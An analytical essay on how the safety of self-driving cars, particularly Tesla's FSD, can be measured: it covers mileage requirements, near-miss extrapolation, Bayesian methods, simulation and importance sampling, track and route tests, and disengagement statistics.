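The last row assumes 95% confidence and 80% power. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a car 20% safer would cause about 99. A count like this typically varies by about its square root, here 10, so the gap of 25 is 2.5 times the usual random variation. A gap of about 1.6 times is needed to limit the chance that a car no safer than human drivers passes the test to 5%. The other 0.8 or so gives a car that is 20% safer an 80% chance of passing. With 5 billion miles, the gap shrinks to 1.6 times the random variation, and a car 20% safer would fail half the time.

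Small improvements over human drivers are almost impossible to show. Showing that a car is 5% better would take 215 billion miles, nearly four weeks of all the driving in the United States. Halving the death rate would be easier to show, taking one to two billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release, which was reasonable when no known fleet had as many as 100 cars.

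### Counting milder crashes

Measuring safety would take fewer miles if we counted something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and that driverless cars will still have them. By his reading of the RAND figures, a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

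The assumption is that the self-driving car's crashes are as deadly, on average, as those of human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 190 crashes per 100 million miles, of which 170 are minor and kill nobody, and 20 are serious and kill 1.1 people in total. Over the same distance, a self-driving car has 40 minor crashes and 30 serious ones. It has 63% fewer crashes overall, but if its serious crashes are as deadly as those of human drivers, it kills 50% more people.

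Self-driving software could easily reduce minor crashes without reducing deaths. Software that never gets distracted should be good at avoiding minor collisions in slow traffic, but it might still misread a junction at 80 km/h. Belts and airbags also don't protect pedestrians. Counting injuries is a sensible compromise, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths and much more similar to them than minor crashes are.

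### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are even more common. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's vehicle test site, says in *Self-driving cars* (2026) that they occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated tests. If that ratio held on real roads, estimating a near-miss rate to within 20% would take 51,000 miles, compared with 51 million for a crash rate. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues in its subtitle that "Crash Prediction Must Learn from What Did Not Happen."

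To estimate how often crashes happen from data on near misses, engineers can use extreme value theory, which insurers use to estimate the risk of floods larger than any on record. They choose a measure of closeness, such as the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Beyond a high enough threshold, values of almost any such measure follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions. The engineers estimate the curve's scale and shape from the near misses and extend it to zero seconds, the point of impact.

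Suppose a fleet drives ten million miles and the time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds 1,000 times, below 1 second 100 times and below half a second 10 times. The count falls by a factor of ten with each half-second. If that continues over the last half-second, the expected number of crashes in that distance is one, even if the fleet has had none. But if the count falls only by a factor of three over the last half-second, the expected number is more than three, and ten events are too few to tell which factor is right.

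The method also assumes that crashes are near misses that went slightly further. That is plausible for a car that tends to brake late, but much less so for one that fails to see a lorry at all, since it may drive normally until it hits one. The method is also harder to apply to FSD (Supervised), because drivers step in before a situation gets close and so prevent many of the near misses the software would have had.

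### Starting from prior evidence

Before a car goes on the road, its makers know something about its safety from design reviews, component tests and simulation. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with data from the miles driven, but the usual methods require a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible crash rate. Nobody has one, so engineers have to make one up, and when the data include few or no deaths, their choice can determine the result.

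Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only one belief that they can defend. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that belief. The method grew out of work on nuclear protection systems and other critical software by researchers including Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars.

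Suppose evaluators are 90% sure that the car's death rate is one hundredth that of human drivers. In the other 10% of cases, the method treats the car as slightly worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is good are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the odds must rise by a factor of 2.1. Every mile without a death raises them slightly, because a bad car would have been more likely to kill somebody. After n miles without a death, the odds have risen by a factor of about e^(λn), where λ is the human death rate per mile. This factor reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure.

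Engineers who start out only 10% sure need 476 million miles. Those who start out 50% sure need about 273 million, almost the same as if they had used no prior evidence.

So the saving depends on how the maker justifies the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop without machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A maker that relies on an end-to-end network alone would struggle to justify a figure close to 90%.

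A company that starts with a bold claim about its car's safety needs fewer miles if no one dies, but many more after even one death. One death raises the conservative formula's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the ordinary calculation's requirement rises from 275 million to about 435 million. The conservative formula's increase is larger because it allows for a worst case in which the engineers' 90% belief was in a nearly perfect car, with one death every thousand trillion miles. A single death makes such a car very hard to believe in.

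### What a software update does to the record

These calculations assume that the car stays the same. By late April 2026 Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD (Supervised), according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). At that pace they would cover 275 million miles in ten days, and 11 billion in a little over a year. But if Tesla replaced the software every six weeks, each version would collect about 1.2 billion miles, enough to show a very large improvement over human drivers but not a 20% one.

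A new version is usually much like the last, so throwing away the old miles at every update seems wasteful. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old evidence carries over. Suppose a version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence in the example above. If engineers are certain that an update is no worse, the update needs no further miles. If they are 99% certain, it needs another 19 million. If they are 80% certain, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version needed, because the old miles provide no evidence about the one case in five in which the update made the car worse.

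It is hard to be 99% sure about a learned network. Liu describes a "seesaw problem", in which engineers train a system to handle one failure and later find a new side of the same problem, or one that had never appeared before. The same mathematics applies when the same software moves to a new city with different roads.

### Many kinds of failure, each very rare

Driving more miles also helps less when a car's remaining failures are of many different kinds. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that self-driving cars will probably reach this point once their developers have fixed the common problems. The distribution of surprises has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very rare situations together make up a large share of the risk.

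Imagine two cars that each crash once per million miles. The first has ten kinds of failure, each of which causes a crash every 10 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each of which causes a crash every 100 billion miles. Both drive 100 million miles, and their makers fix every failure they see. The first car will almost certainly have crashed from all ten kinds, so it now hardly crashes. The second has had about 100 crashes, nearly all of different kinds, and fixing them leaves about 99,900 kinds and lowers its crash rate by 0.1%. It would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the rate this way.

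The Poisson formula works equally well for both cars, so a heavy tail doesn't prevent measurement of the overall crash rate. But it does undermine the plan of driving until problems stop appearing. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that each extra hour of fleet driving mostly brings more of the common scenarios, so rare ones become steadily more expensive to collect. Its main example is roadworks, where odd signs, lanes that don't match the map and workers directing traffic by hand can occur together.

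Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events combined with the huge number of things that can vary in a traffic scene, rather than to the shape of the distribution's tail. Nearly all the data from ordinary driving contains almost no information about dangerous events, so a network has little to learn from.

Liu and Feng support this with a theorem about training. A network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, which way to adjust its parameters. If one example in a million is safety-critical and the ordinary examples cancel out on average, the variance of that estimate is at least a million times what it would be if it used only the critical ones, which makes the useful signal hard to separate from the noise. They write that standard methods for rebalancing data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand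 to one, while in driving the ratio often exceeds a million. As a car improves, it also has fewer critical events to learn from.

They see three ways forward: finding or generating more dangerous events, which are too rare on real roads; building networks that reason better about situations they have never seen; and avoiding danger, for instance by driving more defensively. Most of the newer work takes the first route. Liu's group reported in 2026 that training on near misses as well as crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test facility. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) picks test cases from a very large study of everyday driving, so that the set is representative but also includes high-risk corner cases. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World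 Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to make simulated ones more realistic.

### Musk's 10 billion miles

In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk* reports that he was answering Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and Rivian, who had argued that rivals could not catch up with Tesla through simulation and limited road testing. Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) put Tesla's total at the time at about 7 billion miles and accused Musk of raising an earlier figure of 6 billion. The accusation is slightly unfair, since the 6 billion was his estimate of the miles needed for worldwide regulatory approval.

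Tesla passed the threshold in the spring. Carscoops reported that the company's safety page showed 10.03 billion miles in May, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities.

Ten billion miles is a very large sample. Average drivers would cause about 110 deaths over that distance, so a full count of the deaths would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. But the estimate would be an average over many software versions, and it would describe supervised driving.

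Supervision makes a bigger difference than the updates do. Suppose 50 people died in those 10 billion miles, all because of software errors that the driver failed to catch. If drivers catch half of the errors that would otherwise be fatal, the software alone would have killed 100 people, slightly fewer than human drivers would have. If they catch 99%, it would have killed 5,000, about 45 times as many as human drivers. The death count is the same in both cases, and more supervised miles would only give a more precise estimate of the death rate with supervision.

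Musk was talking about training data, though, which makes his threshold easier to defend. By the rule of three, a situation that comes up once every 3.3 billion miles has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 10 billion miles. Something that happens once every 100 million miles, which a test fleet might never meet, should appear about 100 times. Tesla's customers also drive in far more places than any test fleet, and when one of them takes over, the car has a recording of something that may have gone wrong. The network does not need to see every situation either. People learn to drive in less than a hundred hours and mostly cope with situations they have never met.

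Rare cases are also hard for a network to learn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analyse a small network whose common examples have more than one right answer, as driving situations often do. The signal from a rare case grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the noise from common cases grows with the square root of that amount. A case that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much data. In their model, going from 7 to 10 billion miles would reduce the unlearned share of driving by about 8% if the tail of rare cases is moderate, and by less than 4% if it is heavy.

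Both authors work for Mobileye, which competes with Tesla, and their toy network differs greatly from FSD. Their model also draws examples in proportion to how often they occur. A company with billions of miles can select the rare ones and train on them much more often, which is probably the best reason to want so many miles. Tesla has proposed a "shadow mode" that would find such events by comparing the driver's actions with what the software would have done, but Liu and Feng found no details of it in the literature.

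The main weakness of the threshold is that Musk said the miles were needed, not that they would be enough, so Tesla can pass 10 billion without proving him right or wrong. Customers still have to supervise, although in November a Tesla statement reposted in Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026) gave a total of 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles) of assisted driving. That total may include simpler features than FSD.

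Measuring the death rate of unsupervised cars requires miles driven without a supervisor. If 100,000 owners let their cars drive themselves for 30 miles a day, the cars would cover 275 million miles in about three months. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, about three people would die in that time.

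## Simulation, track tests and fixed test routes

Testers can create dangerous situations in a simulator, on a closed track or on a public route full of difficult junctions, instead of waiting for them to come up on ordinary roads. For example, they can use a dummy to stage a child running out from behind a parked van 500 times in a week and see how the car reacts. It is harder to work out what the results mean for driving on ordinary roads.

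### Recorded, rebuilt and generated drives

Engineers usually start with a scenario, which describes a road, the other road users and what each of them does. In a cut-in scenario, another car moves into the gap ahead, and engineers vary its speed, the size of the gap and how hard it brakes afterwards. Five such quantities with ten values each give 100,000 versions, which a simulator can handle. Ten quantities give ten billion versions, so engineers have to choose which to run.

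Developers can avoid inventing scenarios by replaying real drives. They feed recorded camera video to new software and compare its steering and braking with the human driver's. But the video does not respond to the software, so if the software would have braked a second too late, the next frames still show the car slowing in time because the human braked.

Closed-loop simulators solve this by redrawing the scene from wherever the software steers the car. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving system openpilot, uses simulators that rebuild real scenes in this way. In one of them, AlpaSim, the other road users still follow the recording. If the software stops for an amber light that the original driver drove through, the recorded car behind keeps going and hits it, although a real driver would probably have stopped.

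A rebuilt scene also depends on what the original cameras captured, so it reproduces new or fast-changing situations poorly. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a learned world simulator, a neural network that generates what the cameras would see next as the car moves.

Learned simulators can make bad driving look safe. According to *ReSim* (2025), earlier ones learned only from expert driving, so they consistently predicted safe outcomes, even when that was inaccurate. Experts almost never steer towards an oncoming lorry, so a network trained on their driving has few examples of what happens next and may generate a near miss where a real car would crash. *ReSim* adds dangerous driving from a conventional simulator to the training data.

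Tesla has a learned simulator too. According to Merritt's summary of Elluswamy's talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), testers can add a pedestrian or a car cutting in, and can replay past failures to check a new version of the software. Replaying failures is probably the most useful of these for a safety case, because it can reveal whether an update has brought back an old mistake. But if Tesla trains both the simulator and FSD on video from its customers' cars, a situation missing from that video will be missing from both. None of the eight studies on Tesla's European dashboard uses simulation.

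### Turning staged crashes into a crash rate

A car that crashes in 10 of 1,000 staged runs may still be safe in ordinary traffic, because the testers made dangerous situations far more common than they really are. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. Suppose one overtaking driver in 10,000 cuts in dangerously close in real traffic, and the car hits 2% of those who do. In the simulator, the testers make half the overtaking drivers cut in that close.

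| | Ordinary traffic | Staged test |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 5,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Close cut-ins | 500 | 500 |
| Crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Crashes per encounter, unweighted | 2 per million | 10,000 per million |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Crashes per encounter, weighted | 2 per million | 2 per million |

The weight is the probability of the situation in real traffic divided by its probability in the test, here 0.0001 divided by 0.5, or 0.0002. The ten staged crashes therefore count as 0.002 of a crash in 1,000 encounters, or two per million. The test gives the same crash rate as ordinary traffic with 5,000 times fewer encounters.

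This works only if the testers know how often drivers cut in that close. If it happens once in 5,000 times, the true crash rate is twice their estimate.

Every situation that could cause a crash must also have some chance of appearing in the test, and even that may not be enough in practice. Suppose the same car also crashes once in every million ordinary encounters because it sometimes brakes hard for a shadow, which brings its true rate to three per million. The test includes 500 ordinary encounters, which together have a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing such a crash. The method is still right on average over many repetitions, but almost every team that ran this test once would get two per million and miss a third of the risk.

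### Training traffic to be dangerous

Feng, Sun and colleagues published the best-known use of importance sampling on self-driving cars, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, in *Nature* in 2023. They trained a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move. Otherwise, the traffic behaved as it does in recordings of real drivers.

Changing only a few moves keeps the weights from growing too large. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per time step, and the ratio is 1 at any step where the network doesn't change how traffic moves. If the network changed every move slightly, the weight would be the product of hundreds of ratios other than 1, and a few runs with huge weights could determine the result.

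Because dangerous moments are rare, the team trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible within about a second, deleting the rest and joining these together. They tested this method on a simpler task, in which the network had to cause as many crashes as it could. The network learned the task with 99.3% of the time steps deleted, while an identical network trained on all the data did not.

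The first full experiment was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane motorway. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs on average, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic, but after weighting, the overall crash rate and the rate for each type of crash matched those in ordinary traffic within the precision of the experiment. The method was also about 2,000 times faster at a simulated German roundabout and about 900 times faster on 25-kilometre trips.

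The team then tested a real Lincoln, driven by the open-source system Autoware, among virtual cars on two test tracks. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. With ordinary traffic, this would have taken more than 20 million runs on each track.

An estimate that could be 30% out can't distinguish a car 20% safer than human drivers from one that only matches them. More runs can fix this. Tripling the precision takes nine times as many, or about 820,000 on the simulated motorway. Covering everything else that varies on a road is harder. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not weather, roadworks or signs. Their benchmark for ordinary traffic was also a simulation, so the agreement shows that the weighting works but doesn't establish that the simulated crash rate matches the real one.

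A network that searches for crashes can also find ones that are unfair tests of the car. In one example from the 2023 paper, three cars surrounded the test car and left it no way out. A careful human would have crashed too, so the example shows little about whether the car is safe enough. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) searches for dangerous movements while limiting how far they stray from normal traffic. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) attributes responsibility for the outcome, which would help testers exclude crashes the car could not have avoided.

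### How well simulated results match the road

A simulator can be wrong in two ways. It can produce *false alarms*, where the car fails in simulation but would succeed on the road, which wastes engineers' time. It can also create *false confidence*, where the car passes in simulation but would fail on the road.

*Cam2Sim* (2026) shows a clear case of false alarms in a comparison of the same driving system on a real road, in a standard simulator, and in a simulator with images rebuilt from camera recordings. The car never finished the course in the standard simulator, but with rebuilt images it finished every time and stayed closer to its real-road path. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that the artificial images caused the failures. Engineers who used only the standard simulator would have looked for driving faults that the car didn't have.

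More realistic images do not always make a test more accurate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, points out that better images may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a fail when the car has barely enough room to brake. It found that 132 of the studies compared simulation with reality directly, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as crashes or near misses. Only eight tested a complete end-to-end system, the kind Tesla uses.

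They call for paired tests, in which the same system meets the same situation in simulation and on the road, and for researchers to report both the failures the simulator misses and its false alarms. A single agreement rate can hide missed failures. Suppose a car goes through 1,000 paired tests and fails 20 of them on the road. The simulator reproduces 15 of those failures, misses five, and adds 15 false alarms. Its results match the road results in 98% of the tests, but it misses a quarter of the real failures.

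Some studies validate a simulator only against another simulator. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) offers an alternative to closed-loop testing that needs less computation, and its scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results across 83 driving programs. This makes it useful to developers, but the closed-loop results also came from a simulator.

### Tesla's track tests

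A closed-track test uses a real car with real cameras and brakes, so fewer parts of the test can be wrong than in a simulation. In November 2024 Tesla published 16 videos of FSD handling staged dangers on closed courses, including a child crossing in front of a fast-moving car and vehicles pulling out from behind an obstruction. According to Teslarati, the tests used version 12.5.6.3, the latest Tesla had widely released. Elluswamy said real events from customers' cars had inspired the tests, and that track testing was one of more than ten methods Tesla used to validate FSD.

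The videos show that the car can handle these situations, but not how reliably. If the car stopped for the child only half the time, Tesla would still get a good video in about two attempts. By the rule of three, Tesla would need about 300 attempts without a failure in each of the 16 situations to show that the car fails less than 1% of the time.

### Six difficult city routes

Tesla does report success rates in Study 7 on its dashboard. Between June and November 2025, its trained drivers supervised FSD on one fixed route in each of Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen, completing 611 runs in total. Tesla planned the routes to include many difficult features and says it had not trained the system on these routes. Each encounter with a listed feature, such as a roundabout or a pedestrian crossing, counts as one test. The car fails a test if the driver has to step in to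 keep it safe or stop it from breaking the law.

| Feature | Tests | Failures | Tests per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to trams | 1,181 | 0 | no failures |
| Yielding at bike lanes | 7,108 | 10 | 711 |
| Pedestrian crossings | 47,474 | 161 | 295 |
| Roundabouts | 6,974 | 74 | 94 |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 40 |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 14 |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 103 |

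The car did well with pedestrians and cyclists, but much worse with lights and signs. A driver stepped in at one traffic light in 40. Tesla does not say how often the car was about to run a red light. About 21,000 of the tests took place in rain, and 0.7% of those failed, compared with 1% overall. This is encouraging for a system that relies on cameras, although the tests ended in November and missed most of the winter.

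Multiplying each route's length by its number of runs gives a total of about 22,900 km, which works out to one failed test every 10 km, or about every 19 minutes at the driving times Tesla lists.

This figure would be too pessimistic for ordinary driving, because Tesla deliberately made the routes hard and says they don't represent typical roads. One intervention may also count as a failure in several tests, for example at a junction with both a traffic light and a pedestrian crossing. On the other hand, Tesla counts interventions only within its listed features, so the figure omits any that happened between them. Tesla also trains these drivers to use the system with as little human input as possible, and they may wait longer than a customer would before stepping in.

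The number of tests also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The drivers encountered each feature about 100 times on average, so the 233,000 tests cover only about 2,300 places. The roundabout tests probably come from 60 or 70 roundabouts. Tesla gives a 95% confidence interval of 98.67% to 99.15% for the pass rate at roundabouts, but this treats every test as independent. If the car can't handle one roundabout's layout, it may fail there on every run, and another 100 runs there would reveal little about the other roundabouts in Europe.

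Tesla also reports no safety-critical events, a term the study's text does not define. In each failure, a trained driver decided that the car needed help to stay safe or legal, though some failures were surely minor, such as driving in a bus lane. The record doesn't show what would have happened without that help. Tesla could estimate this by simulating the next few seconds as if the driver had not stepped in. The dashboard includes no such estimate, so "zero safety-critical events" describes how the car and its driver performed together.

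### A million miles with trained drivers

In Study 6, Tesla's engineering cars drove 993,940 miles on ordinary European roads with FSD (Supervised), and the company observed no major or minor collision "due to FSD performance". By the rule of three, the rate of such collisions could still be as high as about 3 per million miles.

For comparison, European customers driving their Teslas manually, with automatic braking and other active safety features, had about 0.3 major and 0.9 minor collisions per million miles, according to Study 5. At that rate, they would average 1.2 collisions over the distance in Study 6 and have a 31% chance of none. Zero collisions is therefore compatible with a system that is much safer than those customers or one that crashes two and a half times as often as they do.

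Tesla's trained drivers also had no collisions without FSD, in 1.95 million miles driven by hand while collecting training data. Customers would average about 2.3 collisions over that distance and would have a 10% chance of none, so either the trained drivers were lucky or they crash less often than customers do. If they are better drivers, they are probably also better at preventing crashes when they supervise FSD.

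As with customers' supervised miles, what the record implies about the software depends on how many crashes the drivers prevented. Study 6 doesn't report how often drivers stepped in, but suppose they did so once every 100 km, a tenth as often as the car failed a test on the city routes. That would be about 16,000 interventions. If one in 1,000 of them prevented a collision, the software alone would have had 16 collisions, about 14 times as many as customers driving by hand. If one in 100,000 did, it would probably have had none.

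### Known mistakes and unlisted hazards

Staged tests are very good at catching *regressions*, mistakes that an update introduces or brings back. Because the situations stay the same, a change in the results is more likely to come from the software. About 90 runs of Tesla's routes include 1,000 roundabout tests, and at the current rate 11 of those would be failures. If an update raised the number of failures to 30, the company would know before any customer installed it. Tesla hasn't published its results by software version, so outsiders can't check whether it uses the routes this way.

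These tests can also show that a car handles a known hazard in many variations, including some too dangerous to try on a public road. A car that fails to stop for a child-sized dummy on a track isn't ready to drive unsupervised, even if its average safety record is good.

These tests cannot show how much risk comes from hazards that nobody listed. Tesla's 24 types of test have no separate category for a traffic light without power or a police officer directing traffic. Both are easy to add once someone thinks of them. A simulator can combine known hazards in ways its designers never planned, such as a dead traffic light in fog with a cyclist on the wrong side of the road, but it can't add an object or a kind of behaviour missing from its models and data. Tesla's track tests have the same limit because they were based on events its customers had already met on the road.

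## Disengagement counts and the people who supervise

People who supervise a car on ordinary roads encounter hazards that test designers forgot, and they take over when they don't trust the car to handle them. Any switch from system to human control is a *disengagement*. A *necessary intervention* is a disengagement that probably prevented a crash or a traffic violation. The number of miles driven per disengagement, or per necessary intervention, should rise as the software improves, but it also depends on who was driving, how nervous they were, and which roads they used.

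### What California collects

California has required companies that test automated cars to report disengagements every year since 2014. The most recent reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The department says it did not design the reports for comparing companies. The reports leave out commercial service and any system below Level 3.

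Disengagement rates were hard to compare partly because companies had to judge which takeovers counted. Under the old California Code of Regulations, a disengagement counted if the technology had failed or if safe operation required the test driver to take over. Two companies could have the same driving record, with 100 takeovers in 100,000 miles. If one decided that safety required 80 of those takeovers and the other decided that it required five, they would report 1,250 and 20,000 miles per disengagement.

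California has now dropped the disengagement count. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and describes them as covering even precautionary and routine takeovers. That description is broader than the old legal definition, which suggests that it was unclear what belonged in the reports.

California approved the new rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing them in. They require companies to report mileage, crashes, hard braking, driverless cars that get stuck, and certain system failures (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). The department's February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate of more than 5 metres per second squared, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. A car's sensors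 can record this without relying on the driver's judgment. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when an automated car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The system-failure report is the closest replacement for the old count. It covers cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. A failed camera clearly qualifies, but a network that misreads a green arrow may not, since nothing has broken. If companies decide it doesn't, the new reports will omit many of the mistakes that matter most for a system like FSD.

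Tesla files almost nothing in either format. Before the new rules took effect, it had logged 562 test miles with the state since 2016 and none since 2019, and it held only the permit for testing with a person in the driver's seat (NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*). Its 2019 filing listed 12.2 miles and no disengagements, according to Electrek. By the rule of three, that is too few miles to rule out a disengagement every four miles. Customers' driving with FSD (Supervised) doesn't count as testing because the system is Level 2. To apply for driverless testing, Tesla would need a safety case and 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, about 89 times its total.

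### Volunteer trackers and an independent road test

Most public figures for FSD therefore come from volunteers. The largest collection is the FSD Community Tracker, run by Tesla owner Elias Martinez. Volunteers use the car's screen to log problems as they drive. A disengagement counts as *critical* if it involved safety, such as avoiding an accident or stopping the car from running a red light. Disengaging because of a wrong lane or a discourteous merge is non-critical, and a light tap on the accelerator doesn't count as a disengagement.

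Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extracted the tracker's data in mid-2026:

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | Same, city miles only | Drives with no critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 121 | 92.2% | 57.0% |
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 93.2% | 74.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 99.8% | 84.1% |
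| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 99.0% | 64.5% |

The figures come from 387 volunteers across all major versions. Roth does not give the number of miles behind each row, which makes the figure for version 14.1 hard to interpret. Only drivers with early access had that version, and Roth argues plausibly that a few of them had unusually clean drives. Roth calls the uncertainty "extremely wide", yet the accompanying code gives a 95% interval of 9,138 to 9,388 miles. An interval that narrow would normally require about 21,000 critical disengagements over nearly 200 million miles, which a small group of early testers could not have driven. The interval must be wrong or measure something else, and the 14.1 row is best ignored.

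The rest of the table still shows about a tenfold improvement in two years. Much of that is probably real, because the tracker and the definitions stayed the same.

Professional testers have reported far fewer miles between interventions. In September 2024 AMCI Testing, a firm that evaluates cars for the industry, drove a Tesla with FSD 12.5 for more than 1,000 miles in Southern California, in cities, on rural and mountain roads, and on motorways. Its drivers intervened more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles.

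### Why the figures disagree

These numbers differ widely, even within version 12.5. AMCI found 13 miles per intervention, while the tracker shows 273 miles per critical disengagement. Electrek reported crowdsourced figures of 35 miles for version 12.5.2 and 174 for the 12.5.1 releases just before it.

AMCI counted interventions of every kind, which explains part of the gap. But the two Electrek figures used the same definition, and their rates still differ fivefold. The first covers about 2,500 miles and roughly 70 critical disengagements, and the second covers 14,000 miles and roughly 80. If each event were independent, chance alone would almost never produce that large a difference with counts of this size. The events weren't independent, though, if two or three people drove most of the 2,500 miles on the same awkward commutes.

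The disengagement rate depends heavily on where people drive. For version 14, Roth finds 2,524 miles per critical disengagement in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. If Texas volunteers logged a larger share of the total miles this month than last, the overall figure would rise without any change to the software. The mix of city and motorway driving also affects the figure. In January 2025, city driving in the tracker's data averaged just 40 miles per critical intervention, according to Fortune (2025).

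The trend can reverse depending on which disengagements are counted. Between versions 14.2 and 14.3, the share of drives with no critical disengagement rose by a tenth of a percentage point, while the share with no disengagement at all fell from 83% to 65%. Roth attributes the fall to version 14.3.2, which brought back needless braking and navigation mistakes. That version also added a way to record the reason for each disengagement, which may have prompted drivers to log more of them.

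Drivers also differ in how long they wait before intervening. Someone with a child in the back seat may brake as soon as the car seems late to slow down, while Tesla's trained drivers in Europe may wait longer. Volunteers have their own reasons to wait. The tracker recognizes its top contributors each week, according to Fortune (2025), and since version 14.3.3 the car has displayed the driver's intervention-free streak, which gives drivers near a milestone a reason not to intervene. One prominent owner celebrated reaching 1,000 miles in May (Basenor's *FSD V14.3.3 Now Tracks Your Intervention-Free Driving Stats* (2026)).

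Long streaks without an intervention make news, but they are weak evidence. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) describes an owner from Washington state who went 20,000 miles without stepping in. If every car needed an intervention once per 2,000 miles on average, the chance of such a streak would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. At that rate, if all 1.74 million FSD subscribers drove 20,000 miles each, about 80 of them would have such a streak by luck.

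Tesla could settle much of this with its own data. In 2024 it promised a threefold improvement in miles between necessary interventions, but it had never published a baseline. Musk has cited the volunteer tracker as proof of progress while refusing to release the company's numbers. The European dashboard mentions "disengagement rate improvements" and refers readers to Study 4, which contains no disengagement rates.

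### From interventions to crashes

Even a perfect intervention count would not be a crash rate. Most interventions prevent something milder than a crash, or nothing. To estimate how often the car would crash without a supervisor, engineers need two more quantities:

Unsupervised crash rate ≈ (intervention rate × share that would have ended in a crash) + rate of crashes that happen despite supervision

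If a car needs one intervention per 1,000 miles and 1% of interventions prevent a crash, its drivers prevent 10 crashes per million miles. Tesla's dashboard implies that supervised cars in North America still have about 0.8 major and minor collisions per million miles, compared with about 2 for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Without supervision, the car would therefore have about 10.8 collisions per million miles, more than five times the manual rate.

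The result depends as much on the assumed share of interventions that prevented a crash as on the number of interventions. For the unsupervised system to match the manual crash rate, that share could be no more than about one in 800. At the tracker's mid-2026 average for version 14, one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, the limit is about one in 400. A true share that low would be surprising, since "critical" includes swerving to avoid an accident, but nobody outside Tesla knows the figure.

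Roth's ratio of about 2,700 critical disengagements per major crash does not estimate this share, because the crashes in it happened with a driver supervising. Putting one in 2,700 into the formula returns the supervised crash rate that Roth started from.

Roth also projects that FSD will reach Waymo's old disengagement rate, about one per 48,000 miles on a comparable mix of roads, around 2031. The projection rests on six data points. More importantly, that rate would still mean about 21 disengagements per million miles. If one in ten would have been a crash without a supervisor, an unsupervised car would have about 2 crashes per million miles, plus those that supervision fails to prevent.

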